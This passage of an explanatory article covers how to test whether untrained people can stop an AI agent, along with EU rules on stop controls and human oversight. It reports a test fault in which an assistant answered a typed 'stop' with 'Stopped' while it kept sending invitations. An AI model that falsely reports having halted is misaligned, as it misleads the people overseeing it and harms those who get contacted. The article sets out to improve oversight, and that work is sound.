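| Pressed the stop button | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Typed a message | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Closed the app | 5 | 5 | 0 |
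| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 59 | 53 | 6 |

Half of those who tried something acted within 18 seconds. The button halted the agent in about a second. Typing and closing the app never worked, so 22 people failed at their first attempt. Eighteen of them then stopped the agent by pressing the button. The other four typed "stop", saw the assistant reply "Stopped" and went back to their questions while the invitations continued. The last two people never noticed anything wrong. In the group without a fault, two of 30 paused the assistant by mistake, and each resumed it within ten seconds.

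The stop fails the test. Six of the 59 participants failed to stop the machine, which is a success rate of 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 81%. The median of 12 invitations sent per participant understates the harm, because the six who failed each let all 200 go out and account for nearly two thirds of the total.

Everyone who pressed the button succeeded, so a bigger one wouldn't help. The developer should make a typed "stop" halt the program directly and prevent the model from announcing a halt. Because two people noticed nothing, the assistant should also ask before it contacts 200 people. False stops do little enough harm to leave alone. The developer then needs to test the changes on 59 new people, since the first group has already seen the fault and the changes may confuse people in new ways.

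### Who has to take part

The participants should include older people, children if they will use the agent, second-language speakers, and people who can't speak, see the screen or press a button. Beckers's students had problems with the defibrillator mainly because of language, which a test with only native speakers would not have shown. People who use a screen reader or a switch should bring their own equipment, because a stop that works with one screen reader may not show up in another.

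Testing a few people from each group can't establish a success rate. If six blind participants all succeed, the failure rate among all blind users could still be 39%. But six people are enough to find a serious barrier. If half of all blind users can't use a design, at least one of the six will fail in about 98% of tests. The developer should therefore treat any failure in a small group as a fault to investigate, and recruit 59 people from any group that the product mainly serves.

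### When training is a fair substitute

Training is reasonable when the same people use a machine regularly, someone can make sure they keep practicing, and nobody else is likely to need the stop. A factory can meet these conditions. A restaurant can train its staff to stop a robot, but it can't train the guests sitting next to it, who may also need to stop it.

The maker of a consumer assistant could include a ten-second practice during setup, in which the user pauses a harmless job and resumes it. This is worth doing, but the test should then come weeks later and include people who skipped the practice. Beckers and colleagues waited only a week and called for research on whether the skill lasts. Even in their second round, three students trying to press the shock button switched the device off instead.

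Training shouldn't make up for a flaw that the developer could easily fix, such as a button that needs a long press.

### What the law requires

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online copy), the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two dates:

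- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses, and gives the previous date as 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

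Robots come under a separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Its rules on emergency stops are close to those of ISO 13850. The control must be clearly visible and quickly accessible. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. The regulation exempts hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

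The 2026 amendment also limited which provisions of the AI Act apply directly to AI in machines, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A restaurant robot sold in 2027 will still need an emergency stop, because the requirement for one doesn't depend on whether the machine uses AI.

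Dana's assistant appears to fall outside both laws. Machinery must have at least one moving part, and the regulation excludes most information technology, audio equipment and household appliances that other EU product laws cover. That leaves out phones, laptops and smart speakers, and perhaps some home robots. A general assistant that sends messages or edits files is not high-risk just because it can do damage. If an employer used the same assistant to screen job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply. Many chatbots must disclose that they are AI, but disclosure doesn't give anyone a way to stop them. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that this duty was due to apply from August 2026.

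Article 14 is also written for a different kind of user. An introductory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". The organisation using the system assigns them, and the definition of that user in Springlex's annotated copy of the text, *Article 14 Human oversight*, excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

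Neither law requires a test on untrained users. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt, no share of people who must succeed and no duty to confirm that the system has stopped. The machinery regulation comes closer by requiring that people can operate controls "without hesitation or loss of time", but it doesn't specify how to measure hesitation. Technical standards could fill the gap, but as of October 2026 the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), listed only one published standard under the Act, on quality management. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that machinery law has no harmonised standards on AI yet either.

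Without such standards, an auditor might check only that a button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives a possible checklist item that starts with "There is a stop button". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes confirming that a human operator can take control at any time. The keyless cars whose buttons needed a three-second press could have passed either check.

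Langer and colleagues see experiments with real overseers as better evidence than a checklist, but warn that the experiments are expensive, that their results may not carry over to other settings, and that they might need repeating after every update. They suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment if the checklist's results are unclear. Testing a stop is fairly inexpensive, because 59 half-hour sessions take about 30 hours and a record can show whether an agent has halted, though not whether its decisions are fair. A developer can rerun the automated timing checks after every update and recruit new people only when the control, the display or the way the agent works has changed.
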